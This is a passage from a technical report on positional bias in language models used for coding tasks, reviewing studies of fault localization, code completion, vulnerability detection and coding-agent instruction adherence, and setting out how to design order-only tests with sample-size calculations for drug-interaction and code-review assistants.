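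Neither study reports whether the omitted facts came from a particular part of the text. Cui and colleagues provide indirect evidence that position may matter. When they had a language model write questions and answers about long patient records, it drew mostly on the earliest and latest visits. Summaries might have the same gap, but summarizing is a different task, and the visits in between may sometimes contain little worth asking about. A direct test would be to insert the same important event at different dates in a record and count how often it appears in the summary.

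## The order of functions and files in code assistance

Coding assistants, like software that reads patient records, combine many pieces of text and drop some when the input gets too long. In a 2024 experiment, a model correctly identified 57% of faulty Java functions when they came first in a list and 19% when they came last. Most of that gap came from an advantage specific to the first position. In other tests on code, models did better with other positions, and some apparent order effects may occur because some of the text never reached the model.

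### What a coding assistant reads

A code-completion tool fills a gap in a file. Its input contains the code before the gap, the code after it and passages retrieved from other files in the project. A coding agent works in a loop. At each step, the model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the result becomes part of the input for the next step.

| Part of an agent's input | What determines its place |
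|---|---|
| Built-in instructions | The tool's developers |
| Project instructions | The team that writes the file, which the tool loads when a session starts |
| Retrieved files | The search ranking |
| Opened files and test results | The order of the agent's own steps |
| Earlier conversation | Time |
| Latest request | The tool's template |

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how the agent OpenDev shrinks this input as it grows. OpenDev issues a warning when the context window is 70% full. It hides old tool results at 80%, prunes more text at 85%, hides results more aggressively at 90%, and has a model summarize the conversation at 99%. If this process removes an instruction or a file, any resulting mistake comes from missing content, not positional bias.

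The order of files in a prompt, or of methods (functions that belong to a class) in a Java class, usually has no effect on what the program does, so a tester can shuffle them. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (2025), a study of how well models judge code structure, does this to guard against order bias.

### Finding the faulty function

Fault localization means finding the code that makes a test fail. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters!*, gave two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, a failing test, its error trace and a list of the methods the test had run. The models ranked the ten most suspicious methods. The study used 501 real faults from Java projects and 207 from Python projects.

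The best order put the faulty method first, followed by the others in the order in which the program called them. The worst order reversed the whole list. Rafi and colleagues described the orders in between with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of methods in the same order as in the best list, and $D$ is the number in the opposite order. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the Java faults for four of the five orders.

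| Order | $\tau$ | First guess correct (%) | Correct in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty method first | 1 | 57.4 | 70.9 |
| Partly shuffled | 0.5 | 26.1 | 38.6 |
| Random | 0 | 21.2 | 33 |
| Faulty method last | −1 | 19.4 | 26.3 |

On the Python faults, first-guess accuracy fell from about 33% (38% in the abstract) to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern.

Accuracy on the Java faults fell by 38 points in total, 31 of them with the first partial shuffle and only two between random order and the worst order. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4o mini naming the first method in the list for 38% of the faults, whatever that method is, and finding the right one for another 19.4% under any order. If the faulty method comes first in 5% to 10% of shuffled lists, accuracy in random order should then be 21% to 23%, and it was 21.2%.

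Methods late in the list were still less likely to appear anywhere in the ranking. The share of faults in the top ten fell from 86% with the best order to 35.2% with the worst, perhaps because the model partly kept the order of the list it received, as models ranking genes may have done. The worst order also reversed the sequence of calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty method's position. Memorized bugs probably don't explain the drop, because a gap of 20 points remained when Rafi and colleagues repeated a version of the test with renamed methods.

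### Two remedies for long lists of methods

Rafi and colleagues first tried splitting each list into segments. The model ranked the methods in one segment, then received that ranking with the next segment and updated the ranking. The table shows first-guess accuracy on the Java faults.

| Methods per segment | Faulty method first (%) | Faulty method last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5 | 33.9 |
| 40 | 53.9 | 34.1 |
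| 30 | 52.1 | 34.9 |
| 20 | 49.3 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 42.1 |

The paper's results for short prompts suggest that the bias seemed to vanish with ten methods per segment only because it canceled out. The 157 faults with the shortest prompts had about six methods each, and their gap without splitting was 35 points (79.0% and 43.9%). Most of these method lists would fit into one segment of ten, so splitting should have left their results almost unchanged.

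They would then account for about 124 of the 217 correct guesses with the faulty method first, and 69 of the 211 with it last. Among the other 344 faults, the model would have guessed about 93 (27%) correctly with the faulty method first and 142 (41%) with it last. In longer lists, splitting apparently reversed the bias so that it favored the last segment, which is often short.

Splitting the list still looks useful, though it required more calls. With segments of ten, GPT-4o mini got 42% or 43% right at either extreme, compared with 21% for a whole list in random order.

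The second remedy was to put the code most likely to be faulty first. When DepGraph, a neural network trained to find faults from code dependencies and past changes, set the order, GPT-4o mini's first guess was right for 242 faults (48.3%). Sorting by call order, test coverage or length gave 32.5% to 34.9%. However, DepGraph's own first choice was right for 299 faults, so passing its ranking through the language model made the result worse. The model did improve on the ranking from Ochiai, a simple formula based on which tests run which code, raising the number of correct first guesses from 101 to 164.

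A later design, *SieveFL* (2026), has the model judge each method separately before ranking the suspicious ones together. List order can't affect the separate judgments, but it could still affect the ranking.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment on newer models. The closest recent evidence is about file names. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that shuffling file names lowered the accuracy of GPT-6.1 Sol's first choice from 57.9% to 41.4% on 152 bugs. A current model can therefore depend heavily on a cue other than the code itself, but this result doesn't show whether it favors the first file.

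### Reversing the retrieved files

Yusuf, Caumartin and Costa (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, tested file order in a code-completion competition run by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They used BM25 to find the files most similar to the code around the gap that the model had to fill. They then compared the normal order, with the best match first, to the reverse, which put the best match nearest the gap. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the model's text matched the original code, character by character.

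With three Python files, reversing the order raised the average score of three models from 0.62 to 0.64. Yusuf and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may favor text in certain positions, such as close to the gap. Or the reversal may have kept the best file from being cut, because the competition software shortened overlong inputs by removing the earliest text first.

The second cause could have a large effect. Suppose a model has a window of 8,192 tokens, and its input contains three files of 4,000 tokens each and 2,000 tokens of surrounding code. The software has to cut 5,808 tokens. If the files are in ranked order, the cut removes all of the best file and almost half of the second, whereas reversing the order keeps the best file whole.

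The results for individual models point toward cutting. The table shows how much each model's score changed when the order was reversed.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Python, 2 files | 3 files | 4 files | Kotlin, 2 files | 3 files | 4 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum 4B | 8,192 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Codestral 22B | 16,000 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
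| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16,000 | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Mellum, which had the shortest window, gained in all six comparisons, while the other two models had mixed results. The short window may explain this, but Mellum may also be more biased toward nearby text than the other models. With only 47 Python projects and 30 Kotlin projects, some differences are probably noise. Yusuf and colleagues do not establish whether order would matter if everything fit in the window.

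A tester could separate the two causes by using a model whose context window holds all the files and running four versions of each input. Two versions contain the full text, one in each order. The other two use the same orders but leave out the text that a shorter window would have lost. The invented scores below show what each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause | Ranked, complete | Reversed, complete | Ranked, cut | Reversed, cut |
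|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting only | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Preference for nearby text only | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The last two columns, which cover overlong inputs, are the same in both rows, so only tests that include complete inputs can distinguish the causes.

A similar problem affects *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025), which attributes a failed repair to the "lost in the middle" effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not fix a program when its prompt included a failing test input of more than 3 MB, but succeeded when a tool reduced that input to three lines. The original input was probably about a million tokens or more, far beyond the model's window, so much of it may never have reached the model. Even if it had, the reduction changed the input's length as well as the position of the important lines, so the result does not show that position caused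 the failure.

### Vulnerabilities near the end of a file

A model used for security review needs to find a flaw wherever it is in a file. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 794 real files with known vulnerabilities. These were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser; SQL injection, which turns user input into database commands; and path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder. The models were less likely to find vulnerabilities deep in a file, but only long files can have flaws that deep, so this result doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of file length.

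In a second experiment, Sovrano and colleagues moved 15 vulnerabilities through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters in steps of 500 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other code from the same project. All six models were less likely to find a flaw near the end, a pattern Sovrano and colleagues call "lost in the end". The experiment produced 530 file versions for each type of flaw, but from only five vulnerabilities per type, so the results may not hold for other vulnerabilities.

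The answer format may explain part of the effect. The prompt called for a single faulty line, and the models nearly always reported one. GPT-4o's published accuracy and recall for cross-site scripting imply that it reported a flaw in about 511 of the 543 files (94%) that developers had already patched. A model that reports flaws this often, and can name only one line, may choose the first suspicious one. Consistent with this, wrong answers in the longer files clustered near the beginning. Letting the model list several lines would show whether it had also detected the later flaw.

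Splitting the files into chunks raised the share of vulnerabilities found, by 37% on average relative to whole files. GPT-4o found 40.7% of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with chunks, up from 30.9% with whole files. But each chunk gives the model another chance to answer, so the share would rise even without positional bias. Splitting also caused more false alarms, because a chunk can contain a risky line without the code elsewhere in the file that makes it safe.

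### Recalling code and applying it

Other tests found the opposite preference. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026) placed the code needed for a question at the start, middle or end of a long input of unrelated code. The table shows percentage accuracy on open questions with 128,000 tokens of code. There were 114 questions about Java and, judging by the percentages, 75 about COBOL, an old language still common in banking and government.

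| Language | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Llama-3.1-405B | 52.6 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| | Granite-4-8B | 39.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| | Qwen3-30B-thinking | 62.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| COBOL | Llama-3.1-405B | 40.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| | Granite-4-8B | 20.0 | 32.0 | 69.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-thinking | 69.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 |

Granite's gap of 49 points in COBOL is much too large to be chance. Software cutting off the start of overlong inputs is also an unlikely cause, because Granite had a gap of 47 points at 64,000 tokens, half the length it could accept. The only thinking model hardly favored any position. This fits earlier evidence that long reasoning can reduce the bias, but one model isn't enough to show that reasoning was the cause.

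In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) placed a short function at 11 positions among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in total. The larger models reproduced the function word for word more than 95% of the time at every position, but they were less accurate at predicting what it would return when it was closer to the middle. A perfect retrieval score, such as the 100% that *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports for its own model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, therefore doesn't show that a model can apply the code it finds.

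The drop was steepest on SemTrace, a set of generated functions that add or subtract arbitrary numbers, so that a model can't predict the result from familiar code. Štorek and colleagues report a median drop of 92.73% relative to each model's score at its best position. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B fell from about 58% to 5%, which is a drop of 53 percentage points, or 91% in relative terms. The same model scored 85% with no other functions in the input, so the extra length lowered its score by about 27 points even at the best position.

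The scoring also magnifies the drop. Each function produces four to ten numbers, and an answer counts only if all of them are correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of seven numbers right with probability $p$ gets the whole answer right with probability $p^7$:

$$0.93^7 \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.65^7 \approx 0.05.$$

A fall from 93% to 65% on individual lines is enough to explain nearly all of the collapse. The fall is still serious because one wrong line can break a program.

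GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly on SemTrace at every position until Štorek and colleagues used longer numbers. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model had memorized the answers to simple sums. Alternatively, the original task may have been too easy for any bias to show, as with exam questions that a model answers confidently.

The position of the question may help explain why these three studies disagree. Sovrano and colleagues put the question before the file, and models did worst on code at the end. Štorek and colleagues put it both before and after the code, and models did worst on code toward the middle. If Maharaj and colleagues put it after the code, as is common, models in all three studies did worst on code far from the question. The tasks and models also differed, so a direct test would need to move the question while keeping the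 code in place.

### Early instructions in long sessions

Many coding agents read a file of project rules at the start of a session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. McMillan tested this rule at five positions in a 250-line file, with 50 sessions per position.

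| Line | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment (%) | 67.7 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 61.8 |

The differences were not significant. McMillan concludes that the test rules out effects above about 6 points, but seems to have calculated that margin as if all the functions were independent. Functions from the same session are likely to resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider. The file was also only part of the agent's input, so moving a rule within the file changes its position in the whole input only a little.

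Compliance changed more during a session, with each additional function lowering its odds by 5.6% on average. At that rate, a model that obeyed the rule 70% of the time for its first function would obey it about 57% of the time for its eleventh. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it.

As a session grows, the rule gets farther from the end of the input, the input gets longer, and the agent's own functions without the comment may serve as bad examples. Compliance also depends on the type of code. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late in it in component files, but stayed high in page and layout files. In a task that added a login system, compliance did not decline steadily. Among sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission was at the fourth function, which is early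 for a problem that depends on a very long input. To isolate the effect of position, a tester could save a session at one point and move only the rule.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* also reports that early instructions had less effect after about 15 tool calls, but this is the developers' observation, not a controlled test. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions at several points and found that models drifted from their usual manner as assistants, which doesn't necessarily mean that they stopped obeying instructions.

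Shortening the conversation is a separate cause of failure. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) restarts a single coding session from just before the software first shortened its history, then continues it under different shortening methods. Because everything up to that point is identical, the comparison can show how the choice of method affects what follows, at least in that session. If a summary omits a rule, the remedy is to restore the rule, not to reorder the remaining text.

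### What compilers and tests miss

Code has automatic checks that most medical text lacks. If an assistant overlooks a file and calls a function by the wrong name, the compiler or the first test run will usually expose the mistake. No comparable program rejects a patient summary that leaves out an allergy. But tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A program with a missing security check can still work for every legitimate user, so tests of normal use can miss the omission.

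*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a faulty repair that passed its tests, though position did not cause the fault. A program that read messages from a device needed one check that enough data remained, but the model added six. When a message was cut short, one of the unnecessary checks made the program read part of a timestamp as status information. The repair passed because no test used an incomplete message.

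Human reviewers may catch what tests miss, but their attention can also depend on order. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that most review platforms list changed files alphabetically. Files listed first later needed a bug fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. This correlation doesn't show that position caused the difference, because files with different names may also contain different kinds of code. Replacing the reviewer with a model doesn't remove the problem, because models that judge code can also have positional biases (*Bias in the Loop*, 2026).

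### A permission check in the fourth of nine files

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to add a PDF export to a hospital's record system. The assistant receives nine files of 3,000 tokens each. The fourth defines a function called `require_access`, which blocks users who aren't on the patient's care team. The assistant writes this:

```python
def export_record(record_id, user):
    record = load_record(record_id)
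    log_export(user, record_id)
    return make_pdf(record)
```

The code should call `require_access(user, record)` before it creates the PDF. Without that line, any employee who can log in can export any patient's record. The program runs, and its tests pass if the only export test uses the patient's own doctor.

The programmer should first check whether the fourth file reached the model. The files and the 1,000-token request total 28,000 tokens. If the tool keeps only the last 16,000, it removes exactly the first four files. Reversing the file order would move the permission check to sixth place, where it would survive the cut. The assistant might then write correct code, and the programmer could easily mistake the loss of content for positional bias.

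If the file did reach the model, the programmer can put it first and then last, keep the other eight files in the same order, and repeat the request 20 times for each position. The table shows how often the assistant included the check in three invented results.

| File 1st | File 4th | File 9th | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 18 | The file's position affects the result |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | The model often misses the check wherever it is |
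| 20 | 19 | 20 | The original omission was a rare error |

Asking the assistant to quote `require_access` would not be enough, since a model can reproduce a function perfectly and still fail to apply it.

Moving the file helps only if the assistant received it but overlooked it. A more reliable fix is to put the permission check inside `load_record`, so that no new function can obtain a record without passing the check, and to add a test in which an unauthorized user tries to export a record. Both measures work even if the assistant never received the file.

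## Designing a test that changes only the order

A test for positional bias gives a system the same content in different orders and compares the outputs. Many published tests also changed something else, such as the length of the text or its wording. A team testing its own system can avoid this by having a program reorder complete items and by logging exactly what reaches the model. Repeating each order also lets the team measure random variation.

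### Where order is arbitrary

The team first lists every place where software or a person sets the order of items. For each one, it asks whether an expert would lose information if the order changed.

| Items | Safe to reorder | Leave in order |
|---|---|---|
| Options or categories | Diagnoses in a menu | "All of the above"; scales from mild to severe |
| Pairs | Two drugs, two guidelines | A file before and after a change |
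| Retrieved passages | Passages from different documents | Consecutive parts of one document |
| Patient record | Allergies | Dated notes, changes of dose |
| Code | Files in a proposed change | Statements in a function |

Some sequences carry meaning that isn't obvious from the items themselves. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of developers, found that some reviewers relied on the order of commits (the saved steps of a change) to understand what the code's author had done. A test of a coding tool should therefore keep commits in sequence and reorder only the files within each one.

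Because each patient note has a date, shuffling the notes removes no facts, but even a doctor would find the result harder to follow. A fairer test keeps the notes in order and moves one self-contained fact, such as an allergy.

A short program can check that only the order has changed. It splits the original and reordered inputs into items, sorts the two lists and confirms that they match. This catches a dropped passage or a rewritten sentence, but not a phrase like "the guideline above" that now points to the wrong text. Someone should therefore also read a sample. Labels such as "Document 4" should follow the same rule as in the real system. If its template numbers documents by position, a document that moves takes the number of its new position.

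### Comparing outputs without an answer key

A request to summarize a patient's asthma care or review a code change usually has no answer key, unlike an exam question. Metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chen, needs no key because it checks a relation between two outputs. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 12.7 and −12.7, so a tester can catch a fault without knowing what the result should be.

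Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

A test of order uses two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that contain the same items in a different sequence (the input relation $R_i$). If the inputs satisfy $R_i$, the outputs must satisfy the output relation $R_o$, which is usually that the answers have the same content.

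The method suits open clinical and coding tasks because a team can use real requests without paying experts to write reference answers. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that runs such tests on unlabeled text. The team still has to decide what counts as the same answer, and for code it should compare what the programs do. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, all of them correct.

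Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of input change. The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an input change that altered the text too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

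Shuffling single sentences is risky because a word like "it" may end up referring to something else. Such shuffling broke the relation in 14% of tests. Reordering complete items largely avoids this problem.

A metamorphic test can't detect an error that appears in every order. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the outputs satisfied the relation being tested even though the model's original answer was wrong, so a team also needs some questions with known answers. For open-ended requests, a changed answer isn't always an error, because two treatments may both be reasonable.

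### Measuring random variation

A model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so the team needs to know how often this happens before attributing a difference to the order. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. The team may also be unable to set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users do so.

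*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that, at temperature 0, 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the inputs were repeated exactly and 57% were distinct when the inputs were altered. Without the exact repeats, the entire 57% could be mistaken for an effect of the alterations.

In a simple design, the team runs every question twice in each of two orders. They then calculate how often two runs of a question in the same order disagree, averaged over both orders, and how often two runs in different orders disagree. If these rates are 6% and 14%, the 8-percentage-point difference is evidence of an order effect.

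The excess of disagreement between orders over disagreement between identical runs can understate a change in probabilities. Suppose a model chooses drug A over drug B 50% of the time in one order and 70% of the time in the other. Identical runs disagree 50% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, an average of 46%. Runs in different orders disagree 50% of the time. The excess is only 4 points, although the probability of choosing drug A changed by 20 points. For the most important decisions, the team should run each order many times and compare how often each answer appears.

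The test shouldn't discard questions whose answers vary between identical runs. According to *M-GATE*, the variation that remains at temperature 0 is limited to the few questions where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. Those are also the questions where order is most likely to change the answer.

The test should use the same temperature as the deployed system. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from question to question. The team should also alternate the orders over time. If it runs one order on Monday and the other on Friday, a model update in between could look like positional bias.

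### Rotations, swaps and sweeps

With four answer options, a test can use the four rotations instead of all 24 orders, but rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other. For options w, x, y and z, x comes directly after w in three of the four rotations. The orders wxzy, xywz, yzxw and zwyx avoid this with the same number of runs. Each option still appears once in each position, and it comes directly after every other option exactly once.

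Whenever the options are lettered, the program must replace each chosen letter with the text of the option it labeled before comparing answers. If the answers still differ, repeating the test without letters helps to distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position in the list.

The team should run every pair in both orders. Giving each pair in one random order, as in the study of authentic and sham guidelines, can reveal an average preference for the first item but can't show which decisions depended on the order.

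For passages, facts in a record or source files, a position sweep moves the one item needed for the task and keeps the others in their original order. With 20 passages, the needed one might go 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th. The team should include the position where the deployed system would normally put it.

The model must also need the passage to answer the question, since a model that knows the answer from memory will get it right wherever the passage is. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026), a study of retrieval systems, kept only questions that the system consistently got wrong without documents and right with them, over ten trials.

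A test of order should use only the first of these conditions. Keeping only the questions that the system gets right in its usual order favors that order, because no other order can then score higher. To check that a question is answerable, the team can give the model the needed passage on its own.

### Combining position with other conditions

Positional bias can be much larger in one condition than in another. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2's position spread on answer options was much larger in Chinese than in English. A team that tested every position in English but only one in Chinese would have missed the larger effect, so the test has to vary position and language together.

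Test inputs should resemble those the deployed system receives. The longest should be as long as the longest that users submit, and distractors should be passages that the system's search returns. The test also needs some hard questions, because order can have little effect on questions that the model nearly always gets right. Any solved examples in the deployed prompt should be kept in the test prompt, since they can create or reduce positional bias.

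The number of runs grows quickly if a test covers every combination. Five positions, three lengths, two languages and two kinds of distractor make 60 conditions, or 27,600 runs with 460 questions per condition. A smaller test could use three positions, only the shortest and longest inputs, both languages and only realistic distractors, which leaves 12 conditions and 5,520 runs.

### The whole system, then the model alone

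Testing the model alone can miss faults in the software around it, so *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applied metamorphic tests to complete document workflows, changing only the documents' format. To test order, testers enter the same request with its items rearranged and let the system search, cut text and assemble the prompt as usual. They log the final prompt and confirm that it still contains the needed item. They then reorder the items in that prompt and send it directly to the model.

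| Whole system's answer | Model's answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model, and possibly earlier steps |
| Changes | Stays the same | Search, cutting or the prompt template |
| Stays the same | Changes | A step that sorts the items and hides the model's bias |

Kim and colleagues changed either the stored documents before the search or the passages after it, and found that the two methods reveal mostly different faults. Both methods found only 12% to 45% of the faults that either found, depending on the dataset. On one set of financial questions, splitting passages in two caused failures in 14.7% of cases when done before the search and 2.0% when done afterward, so most of the failures from splitting before the search must have involved the search itself. Their system retrieved only one passage by default, so the study provides little evidence about passage order,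 but the same comparison can be used to test it.

### How many questions

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and on how much the scores vary. For one run per question at each of two positions, Miller's formula reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The value 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$. The variance $\sigma^2$ depends on whether both positions use the same questions.

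Suppose accuracy is about 80% and the team wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. With separate questions for each position, the variances add up:

$$\sigma^2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32, \qquad n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.32}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000.$$

The team needs about 1,000 questions per position, or 2,000 in total.

Using the same questions in both positions is more efficient, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose 15% of answers change between right and wrong, with 10% of questions lost and 5% gained when the item moves. The difference for each question is then −1, 1 or 0, which gives

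$$\sigma^2 = 0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475, \qquad n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1475}{0.05^2} \approx 460.$$

This design needs 460 questions and 920 runs. The table shows how the required number of questions varies with the share of answers that change and the size of the difference to be detected.

| Answers that change | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 460 | 110 |
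| 25% | 4,900 | 780 | 190 |

A pilot with 50 to 100 questions gives a rough estimate of the share of answers that will change when the order does. For the analysis, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that go from right to wrong with the number that go from wrong to right and leaves out the rest.

Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong number of questions for this design. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of scores. The correct number was 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 when the user multiplied the number for separate groups by 1 minus the correlation. A test with 515 questions would have much less than the intended 80% power.

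These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about each of 46 patients provide less information than 460 questions about different patients, because one unusual record can affect ten results. For a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for this grouping. Reducing it to the level calculated without grouping would take about nine times as many passages.

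Repeating questions can partly make up for having too few. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking ten times as many questions once each would take the same number of runs and lower it to about 4.2 points, so new questions are better when the team can get them.

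A different calculation applies when the team wants to show that changes are rare. If 1% of answers truly changed with the order, the chance of finding no changes in 300 independent questions would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If reordering changes none of the answers to 300 questions, the true rate of change is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If one answer changes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Both limits apply only to the orders tested and to similar questions.

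### Choosing the comparison in advance

The team should write down which positions it will compare before it sees any results. Five positions make ten possible pairs. If a model has no positional bias and the team compares every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than a quarter. Picking the best and worst positions afterward has the same problem, as the 22-point gap in the study of patient records showed.

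Correcting for all ten comparisons would raise the required number of questions from 460 to about 790. A single planned comparison needs no correction. For a search system, the team might compare the position where the software normally puts the top result with the middle of the list. The team can still look at the other positions, but it should test any surprising result again on new questions.

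A team also has to fix the number of questions in advance. If it keeps adding questions until a difference becomes significant, it will eventually find one by chance.

### A test plan for a drug-interaction assistant

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads a patient's list of medicines, searches a drug reference, and reports which drugs interact, how, and which one affects the other. Users can enter the medicines in any order. A test that reorders the list must keep each medicine together with its start and stop dates and any instructions, such as taking it an hour before another drug.

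The correct answer sometimes changes when two drugs are swapped in the prompt. For example, the antifungal voriconazole slows the breakdown of the cancer drug axitinib and raises its level in the body. If the assistant labels the drugs A and B by their order, "A affects B" should become "B affects A" after the swap. The simplest solution is to compare the answers by drug name instead of by label.

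*MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a test of models that predict drug interactions. One measure requires the same broad type of mechanism in both orders, and the other also requires the same subtype and a correctly reversed direction. On pairs of drugs that were new to it, the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.977 on the first measure and about 0.78 on the second, so the hospital should check every part of the answer. A baseline model trained to imitate larger ones changed the mechanism type or direction in 51.4% of pairs, though that figure doesn't show how a leading commercial model would do.

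The plan uses 460 pairs with a known interaction and 300 pairs with none.

| Test | What changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | All 760 pairs in both orders, twice each | 3,040 |
| List sweep | The 460 interacting pairs, kept together at the start, middle or end of lists of 6 and 20 medicines | 2,760 |
| Passage sweep | For the same 460 pairs, the passage that describes the interaction is 1st, 5th or 10th of ten | 1,380 |

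The swap and the list sweep test the whole system, and the passage sweep tests the model alone. In the list sweep, none of the other medicines interact with either drug in the pair or with each other. In the passage sweep, the other nine passages discuss the same two drugs without mentioning the interaction. Half of the pairs should involve rarely prescribed drugs, which are probably harder for the model. If staff use the assistant in a second language, the hospital repeats all three tests in that language.

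The planned comparisons are between the original and swapped orders, between the start and middle of the 20-medicine lists, and between 1st and 5th place for the passages. The repeated runs in the swap test measure random variation. The 300 pairs without an interaction show whether the model gives a false warning in only one order. Common drugs will appear in several pairs, so the results aren't fully independent. If no answers changed across 300 pairs, the upper limit on the true rate of changes would therefore be somewhat higher than 1%.

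If swapping two drug names in a query changes the answer, the hospital compares the passages logged for each version. BM25 ignores word order, so it should find the same passages for both, but dense retrieval may not. To test the model separately, the hospital keeps one set of passages and swaps only the drug names in the question.

### A test plan for a code-review assistant

Suppose an assistant reviews a proposed code change and lists the problems it finds. It receives the changed files in alphabetical order, as human reviewers usually do, so a file's position depends on its name, regardless of its importance.

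*Does Order Matter?* cites an experiment in which 106 human reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In the paper's own data, each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. The test must therefore keep the number of files fixed when it moves one of them.

The main test uses 460 past code changes, each covering ten files and containing one bug that developers later found and fixed. The changes should come from private projects, since a model may have memorized public fixes. A program moves the file with the bug to 1st, 5th or 10th place and leaves the others in alphabetical order. A longer version adds 20 unchanged files from the same project and puts the file with the bug in 1st, 15th or 30th place. The two versions take 2,760 runs, and repeating the 5th-place condition once adds 460. The plan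 is to compare 1st and 15th place in the longer version.

About half of the bugs should be visible within one file. The rest should depend on another file, such as a missing call to a permission check that the other file defines. The program keeps the files' names, because a new name could affect the result, and it doesn't reorder lines or commits.

A smaller test uses 300 recent changes with no known bugs. The model reviews each change twice with the files in alphabetical order and twice in reverse, for another 1,200 runs. There is no answer key, so the team compares the problems reported in each run, matching them by file and type and ignoring their wording and order. If runs with the same file order share 70% of their problems and runs with different orders share only 55%, file order probably affects the review. The team should also check whether some files receive no comments in one order,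 since Schilcher and colleagues found that some models left out items from a list.

A team with fewer past bugs can still run the main test, but with 110 changes it could detect only differences of about 10 points or more, assuming that 15% of results change.

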